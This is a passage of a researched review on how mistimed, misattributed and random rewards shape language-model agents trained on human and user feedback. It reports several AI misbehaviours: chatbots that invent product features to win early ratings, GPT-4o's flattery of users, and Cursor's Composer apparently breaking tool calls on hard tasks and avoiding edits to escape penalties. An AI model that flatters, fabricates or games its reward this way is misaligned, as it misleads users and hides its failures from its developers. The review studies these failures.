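In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used the same recordings to improve this later stage. They noticed that the same person could rate nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They think this is mainly because people expect more of an agent as training goes on, but badly aligned ratings could also contribute. Their model learns which of two moments the person rated higher, rather than the ratings themselves. It compares only moments within the same five-second window, which contains ten ratings and therefore 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the model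 treats them as equal.

This helps with changing standards but does not remove a delay. Suppose the agent does well for the first half of a window of ten moments and badly for the second, and the ratings are still a second late after GUIDE's correction. Two of the five bad moments will then have good ratings, and 16 of the 45 comparisons between moments will be wrong. Ten of these treat a bad moment as equal to a good one, and six rank one bad moment above another that was just as bad. No bad moment ranks above a good one, so the model would still learn roughly the right preference, but more slowly.

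Ji and Chen also combined the trainers' judgments by letting 50 models, one for each person, vote on every pair. Voting can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but not a delay that everyone shares. Voting gave the best results in all three games, and in both maze games the agents outperformed those trained with expert-designed rewards. Without voting, the comparisons worked better than GUIDE for the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, but slightly worse in the treasure game for all 50 people.

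Neither study varied the assumed delay or looked for bad habits caused by late ratings. Researchers could test for both effects with the recordings by shifting the same ratings by zero, one, two or three seconds, training a new model on each version, and comparing how the resulting agents behave just after a mistake, when late ratings are most likely to be wrong.

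## Experiments on mistimed and random rewards for language models

A chatbot's language model writes an answer and stops. The software attaches the user's rating to that answer whether it comes after a second or an hour, so programmers don't have to guess the user's reaction time, which they had to do for TAMER, COACH and GUIDE.

But the message may contain hundreds of words. A model working as an agent may also search websites, run programs and question the user many times before anyone judges the result. The software can match the score to the run, but not to the parts of the run that earned it.

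### One score for every step

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight. The agent searches the wrong month, the user corrects it, and the agent searches the right month and books a suitable flight. An automatic check finds the correct booking and gives the run a reward of 1. Every step gets credit, including the search of the wrong month.

Many researchers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the results. The credit for an attempt is

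A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token in the attempt gets this same credit. A token is the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step.

If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Every step of the successful attempt gets a credit of 1.73, and every step of the failed ones gets −0.58. An agent that asked a sensible question about luggage in a failed attempt becomes less likely to ask it again.

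Some of these errors cancel, as in COACH. If all four attempts began with the same wrong search, its total credit is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. If only the successful attempt and one failed attempt began with it, the total is 1.15, and the agent becomes more likely to search the wrong month. More attempts should reverse this error, because the wrong search doesn't help the agent succeed. But more attempts will not remove a useless step that usually accompanies success, such as a needless second search that the agent makes whenever it has understood the request.

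A language model agent that gets a single reward at the end of a run can learn to repeat a useless action, like the agent that always drives straight after turning, but here the useless action can be anywhere in the run. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), assigning credit from a single final reward becomes harder as runs get longer.

### Ratings given before the consequences

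Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what a chatbot learns from such early ratings.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot could see the products' features, so the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper then bought one of the products or nothing.

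A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers and chose the better of two conversations. In one condition it chose straight after the decision to buy. In the other it first received some information about the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. The researchers trained small chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons.

They also calculated what each decision was really worth to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. The score for buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, so the cheapest suitable one scored 1.

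After training on immediate ratings, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B earned an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its advice was worth −0.71 to the shopper. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought something unsuitable. When trained on ratings given in hindsight, the chatbot earned a satisfaction score of only 0.41, but its advice was worth 0.18.

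The first kind of training had taught the chatbot to invent product features. In one example, it claimed that two of three products had 8K resolution when none did. Most of the robot experiments measured only performance, whereas this one links early feedback to a specific bad habit. The ratings went to the right conversations but were too high because the rater believed the chatbot, so the habit did not come from misplaced credit. A trainer who praises a warehouse robot just before its stack of boxes falls over makes the same kind of mistake.

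Waiting helps only because of what the rater learns in the meantime. Liang and colleagues calculate how much a rater can miss by judging too soon. Suppose a rater sees the consequences for N steps, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and the rewards at each step lie within a range of width R. The estimated difference in value between two policies is then wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

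With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after 50. Real shoppers might need weeks to discover a fault, so the researchers had a language model predict the outcome instead. Training on hindsight ratings still produced advice with a positive value (0.12) even when the small chatbot's own model made the predictions.

In the part of the study that involved the timing of human ratings, 200 people each used a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B and rated it twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

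| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, even though one chatbot was misleading them. This is good evidence that early human ratings can be badly wrong. But the researchers did not train either chatbot on these people's ratings. The finding that chatbots learn to mislead from early ratings comes from simulated raters, and real people might be harder or easier to fool.

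The results also cast doubt on using a purchase as the reward. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes agents trained on real shopping sessions that ended in a purchase, and treats the purchase as reliable evidence that the agent met the customer's needs. A purchase comes later than a rating at the end of a chat, but before the customer has used the product. Whether the customer keeps the product would be a better test.

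### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

An early rating still depends on what the chatbot did. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed this dependence, much as experimenters did when they fed pigeons regardless of their behaviour. They trained language models on mathematics problems but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The experiment involved no human feedback or late rewards, but it resembles the extreme case of mistimed feedback, in which timing errors have removed every link between the reward and the behaviour.

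Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, although one would expect a model to learn nothing from them. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding the model only for particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points.

Shao and colleagues argue that training helped the model by making it write Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. With random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this change alone would have added about ten percentage points to the model's accuracy, roughly half of the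 gain.

To test the explanation, the researchers made models begin every answer with a sentence proposing to use Python. This raised the Qwen model's score by 15 points without training, but cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Random rewards did little for other model families, or made them worse, because these models had no useful coding habit to amplify. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never wrote code without being asked to. One version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

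Random rewards discourage an answer as often as they encourage it, so it is not obvious why they should favour a common habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far each round of GRPO training can change a token's probability. With a typical setting, rewards stop raising the probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and penalties stop lowering it once it falls to 0.8 times that value.

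Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show how clipping can favour common tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel. If it has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies. Clipping then blocks some decreases but no increases, and the token becomes even more common.

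The outcome resembles Herrnstein's suggestion that accidental rewards strengthen behaviour that is already dominant. But the cause is different, because clipping is part of the algorithm and has no obvious counterpart in a pigeon.

### Objections to the random-reward result

Chen and colleagues dispute the role of clipping. When they trained the same Qwen model with random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The model's score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping, but those results also varied widely between runs.

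The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose is that random rewards do less damage to strong models, which give fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by luck. If *n* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, the expected loss of useful credit is

n(G − n) / G

In a group of 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the same formula gives the useful credit that accurate rewards would have provided, so on average random rewards remove all of that credit. This can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less during training, but not why it should rise.

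Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen model had already seen the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen could not complete any problems from a newer test this way. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards steadily improved Qwen but random rewards gave no reliable gain. The comparison was slightly uneven because correct rewards included partial credit for near misses, while random rewards were all or nothing. Even so, it is strong evidence that much of the original gain came from remembered problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view and identifies layers in the model that seem to switch it from reasoning to memorised answers.

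The untrained model's starting score was probably too low as well. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better without the standard chat formatting around each question, and that much of its apparent improvement only brought it up to this level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar problem after comparing the scores in several such papers with official and standardised results. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note from the team that ran the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's score by 19.4% without any training.

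Memorized test problems don't explain every gain, though. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random or otherwise faulty rewards helped a Llama model on two tasks, although the model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains on newly generated arithmetic problems.

One experiment compared two versions of the same OLMo-2 model. The earlier version came from the end of general training on web text, and the later one from slightly further on, after training on more carefully chosen material had begun. Both were trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the later version had written them, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. What a model learns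 from random rewards therefore depends on what it could nearly do already, as well as on which answers happen to be rewarded.

This is less reliable than the averages suggest. With the earlier version's answers, the later version went from 13.5% to 80% in its best run. That run accounts for almost all of the average gain, and the other 15 runs gained less than half a percentage point on average.

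*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and describes the question as open. Whichever explanation is right, a rising score is weak evidence that an agent's feedback was accurate or well timed. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a control run with spurious rewards, which would also be a sensible check in experiments on human feedback.

### Crediting each turn from the user's reaction

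A user's next message can help show which part of a run went well. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the reactions in such messages to train customer-service agents. They split each run into segments at the user's messages and credited each reaction to the segment just before it.

A segment received +1 if the user then confirmed something, ended the conversation satisfied or supplied information the agent had asked for. It received −1 if the user asked for clarification, challenged a proposal or changed the goal, and 0 if the reply was vague. The method, called FACA, compares each reaction with the reactions at the same point in other attempts, then adds the result to the credit for the whole run:

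A = A(outcome) + 0.5 × A(reaction)

In the flight example, suppose users reacted badly to the first segment in two of the four attempts, including the successful one, and well in the other two. A(reaction) is then −1 for the search of the wrong month, and its credit falls from 1.73 to 1.23. The agent still gets credit for the mistake, but less than for steps that the user welcomed.

A language model simulated the users, writing their messages and labelling each reaction, and the agent saw only the messages. The study therefore can't show when real people react, but it does test timing, measured in segments instead of seconds. Zhao and colleagues trained otherwise similar agents with the reactions credited correctly, shifted by one segment, randomised or reversed. The table shows how often each agent completed its tasks.

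| How reactions affected credit | Average over nine sets of tasks | Telephone support tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Credited to the segment just before | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Not used | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Shifted by one segment | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Randomised | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed | 15.1% | 17.1% |

Shifting the reactions by one segment removed their whole benefit but did little further harm. The agent was less than a point worse on average than one trained without reactions, and some unfinished tasks counted against it as failures. A reliable reward for the task itself may have limited the damage, as in the *DQN-TAMER* maze.

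Training on reversed reactions left the agent worse than it was before this stage, when it completed 22.7% of its tasks. Feedback that is consistently wrong can evidently do far more damage than feedback that is random or mistimed by one segment.

Zhao and colleagues ran each of these versions only once, and compared their scores without examining which habits the agents had learned from the shifted or randomised reactions. There is stronger evidence that correctly credited reactions help. Over three runs each, they raised the average from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller agent and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one.

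The gains were largest in telephone support, where users change settings on their own phones and can often report in their next message whether the agent's last instruction worked. A shopper may not be able to tell whether the agent has updated an order correctly, and in one set of retail tasks the smaller agent did worse with reaction credit, at 43.8% compared with 52.2%.

Real users can also react several segments late. If the agent books the wrong date in its second segment and the user notices after the fourth, FACA penalises the fourth. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a reaction may have causes other than the segment before it. For example, a user may change the goal for reasons unrelated to the agent, but FACA still penalises the agent.

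Two other recent methods divide the credit differently, though neither involves human timing. *VETTA* (2026) estimates which responses helped and which tokens within each response mattered. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply according to how it changes a simulated user's emotions and relationship with the model.

Methods that learn from real users have to interpret whatever people write next. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains a personal agent while it is in use, from corrections, repeated questions and explicit feedback. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) looks for approving or disapproving words in the user's next message and adjusts which stored memories the system will use. A positive message counts half as much if the system had not retrieved a relevant memory, because memory is then less likely to have caused the approval. This reduces misplaced credit without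 estimating the delay.

*WildReward* (2026) uses follow-up messages from real conversations to judge the response before each one. An ambiguous message counts as approval if the user clearly approved of something within two turns on a similar subject. Like the rule that Suhr and Artzi used in their card game, this lets one piece of feedback cover several steps. But it spreads only approval, and only over two turns, so it would not help when a traveller discovers at the airport that the date is wrong.

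## Records from deployed systems that learn from their users

Several companies have described what went wrong when they trained chatbots or coding assistants on ordinary users' reactions. These products have far more users than any experiment has volunteers, but a user's reaction is often as hard to interpret as a trainer's button press.

Suppose a chatbot solves a problem, the user says thanks, the chatbot replies with a cheerful goodbye, and the user taps a heart on the goodbye. If training on such hearts makes the chatbot say goodbye too often, there are three possible explanations. The user may have meant the heart for the solution, so the software credited the wrong message. The user may have liked the goodbye at that moment, so the credit was correct. Or the scoring may be flawed, so that goodbyes raise the chatbot's score whether or not anyone likes them. Only the first is a credit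 assignment error, although the second may involve feedback given too early.

### Hearts for saying goodbye

Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, developed this habit in a live test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the hearts that users gave to the chatbot's replies. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, and the software credited each heart to the reply the user had selected. The paper does not report how long users took to react.

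The researchers trained a second model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. The chatbot then learned to write replies with a high predicted chance of a heart, while separate rewards encouraged helpfulness and safety. The researchers randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

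| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts, compared with no heart reward | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

In one conversation, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

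Han and colleagues traced the habit to their training data. Users generally gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Because the three versions were otherwise trained alike, this is strong evidence that the heart reward caused the habit. It is weaker evidence of misplaced credit, since nobody asked the users whether they gave the heart for the goodbye or for the conversation before it.

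Han and colleagues recognise that a heart reaction at the end of a conversation may be about something earlier. In a separate test, they trained a model on ratings of single replies instead of comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, and its accuracy fell by only 3%. But every rating in that test concerned the last reply, so the result does not show how accurate a model would be if some of the hearts it was trained on were about something earlier.

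Goodbyes account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" still received hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Much of the rest may have come from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, which the researchers also noticed, so users seem to have liked a good part of what it had learned. But whatever the original hearts were for, the chatbot said goodbye in response to gibberish because the scoring model had learned that farewells earn hearts but not when a farewell makes sense.

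*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about chat models in live use, describes a clearer case of misplaced credit. Users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question, then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, even though the question may have made that answer possible. A model trained to predict these ratings came to favour long answers over clarifying questions.

The same paper reports that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and that the prediction models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. The developers chose not to reward a chatbot directly with these predictions and used them only as extra scores when ranking possible replies. The findings come from a small study and concern the prediction models, so they show what a chatbot would have been rewarded for but not that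 any chatbot learned a habit as a result.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

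In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the suspected causes of a chatbot update's sycophancy. The update added a reward based on these ratings and also changed the chatbot's memory and how recent its training data was. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

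Users rate individual ChatGPT responses, but OpenAI does not say how soon they do so or how it turned the ratings into a reward. It also does not report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared. It calls its explanation an early assessment. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so the recovery can't show which of them contributed to the flattery.

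The second explanation, that users rewarded what they liked at that moment, fits this case best. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company's test compared the new model with the old one, but its measures included the same kind of quick approval that the training had rewarded, so a habit that won immediate approval would look like an improvement.

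In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users may therefore have given their ratings too early, like the shoppers who judged a chatbot's advice before they knew what they had bought.

Ratings of another chatbot, Claude, give some support to this view. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings of these conversations were more often thumbs-up than ratings of conversations in general. When the distortion had actually happened, ratings were well below average if it affected value judgments or actions, but above average if it affected beliefs. A person who acts on bad advice may see the result, while someone who comes to believe something false may have no reason to complain.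 But the comparison is between different conversations, and the people in them may have differed in other ways.

Misplaced credit may also have contributed. *CharacterFlywheel* links ChatGPT's flattery to users' habit of giving a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. If a user was grateful for earlier help but rated a flattering farewell, the flattery got credit for the help. OpenAI's two statements do not mention this possibility and contain no data that could test it.

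### A coding agent that stopped editing

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Cursor, a program for writing software, retrained its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and released a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

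Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The team tracked several signals, including whether the edit stayed in the user's code and whether the user sent a dissatisfied message. In a live comparison, the retrained agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, but the agent also learned two unwanted behaviours.

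The first was to make broken tool calls. A tool call is an instruction to do something outside the conversation, such as open a file or run a command. The software originally discarded any example with a broken call, so an agent that made one on a difficult task avoided the penalty for failing. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but a simple learning rule could produce the same habit without any plan. Suppose that on a hard task the agent makes a valid call in 90% of its attempts and a broken one in the other 10%. Most attempts with valid calls fail, and each penalty makes a valid call less likely. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely even though they are never rewarded. On easy tasks, valid calls mostly earn rewards, so broken calls become rarer.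 The agent would then break its calls mainly on tasks it was likely to fail.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could not be penalized for code it did not write. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward never gave the agent a reason to stop asking. The developers noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

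Both habits arose because the measure had no penalty for avoiding the task. The remaining penalties were for real failures, and faster feedback would not have helped. In Meta's chatbot, by contrast, the heart reward made questions rarer. Neither reward depended on whether a question was useful.

A reward of zero for doing nothing is not always a mistake. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simpler product that suggests the next change as a programmer types. In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

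0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward was more complicated and also depended on the size of the suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If it had as many chances to make suggestions as before, users accepted about as many in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to reject fewer. Credit is easy to assign here because the user responds to one suggestion at a time. A programmer also wants the model to stay silent when it can't guess the next change, whereas someone who has asked Composer for an edit usually wants the edit.

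Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for an agent to get away with such tricks, because people trying to finish their work will object. This is plausible when the harm is obvious. But the team found the drop in editing by monitoring the agent, and does not mention user complaints. Users may not notice a slow increase in questions, especially if each question seems reasonable.

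They also expect future agents to work alone for hours before a user returns to judge the result. That judgment may be more accurate, since the user sees the complete outcome, but it will cover many more actions. A single run can already contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. In an example from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent tries to use a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The one mistake hardly affects the final reward, so the agent learns little from it.

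Cursor corrects the mistake at the step where it occurred. Its software inserts a hint before that step, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates what the model would probably have written with the hint. It then trains the model to behave more like this at that step without the hint. This avoids spreading one late reward over the whole run, but someone or something has to find the faulty step first. Cursor does not report how the model would have done without the hints.

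Cursor and SpaceXAI later trained a model called Grok 4.5, partly on trillions of tokens that included developers' interactions with coding agents.

### Code that users accept and then delete

GitHub found a problem with quick approval in Copilot, its coding assistant. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. It came to think that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to count the characters that users accepted and kept.

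Acceptance is an early signal, and a programmer may delete an accepted line a minute later. A model can also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only what is obvious. Counting the characters that remain addresses both problems, because the count reflects a later judgment and gives more weight to longer suggestions. GitHub's newer model increased this count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, but several other changes to its training could have produced the gains.

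An early version trained by reinforcement learning overcorrected and wrote long suggestions with too many comments. GitHub then added a penalty for unnecessary comments. GitHub describes rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness but does not say that they included users' live reactions, so the excess comments are evidence that the reward measure was incomplete, not that human feedback was badly timed.

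### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how a company traced a strange habit to a reward. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after GPT-5.1 launched, but the company found the cause only several months later, after releasing GPT-5.4.

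The first clue was that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The researchers then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with these words. This is good evidence that the reward favoured particular words as well as the playful style its designers wanted, even though each score went to the answer it was meant for. OpenAI's explanation did not involve live ratings or reaction times.

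The habit also spread beyond the situation in which it had earned rewards. Mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI suspects that the habit entered later training because developers reused answers containing it as examples for the models to copy. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Correcting a reward may therefore come too late if the habit is already in the training data.

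### What the companies left out

Of these live tests, only Meta's compared models that were identical except for the amount of reward from users. OpenAI and Cursor compared versions of their products, which shows whether users preferred the new version overall but not which part of the training caused a particular habit. None of the companies reports changing the timing of feedback, or crediting the same reactions to a different message, to see whether a habit disappeared.

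The published cases are also a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and most of these accounts describe problems the company had already fixed or reduced. The accounts also overrepresent habits that are easy to count, such as using the words "bye" and "goblin". An agent could have learned from misplaced credit to give up on tasks slightly too early or too late without anyone noticing. So finding few clear credit assignment errors in these accounts is only weak evidence that such errors are rare.

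More detailed signals could help developers find the cause of a habit. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, instead of a single reaction like Meta's heart. If a goodbye made a heart more likely but the user less likely to continue the conversation, a developer could see the conflict and penalise the habit, but would still not know what the user gave the heart for.

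To find that out, a company could ask a small random sample of users, just after they tap a heart, which message they meant. It could then train one model with the hearts where users put them and another with the hearts moved to the messages they meant. If only the first model learned to say goodbye too often, misplaced credit would be the likely cause. If both did, the company should look at what its users enjoy or at how it calculates the score.
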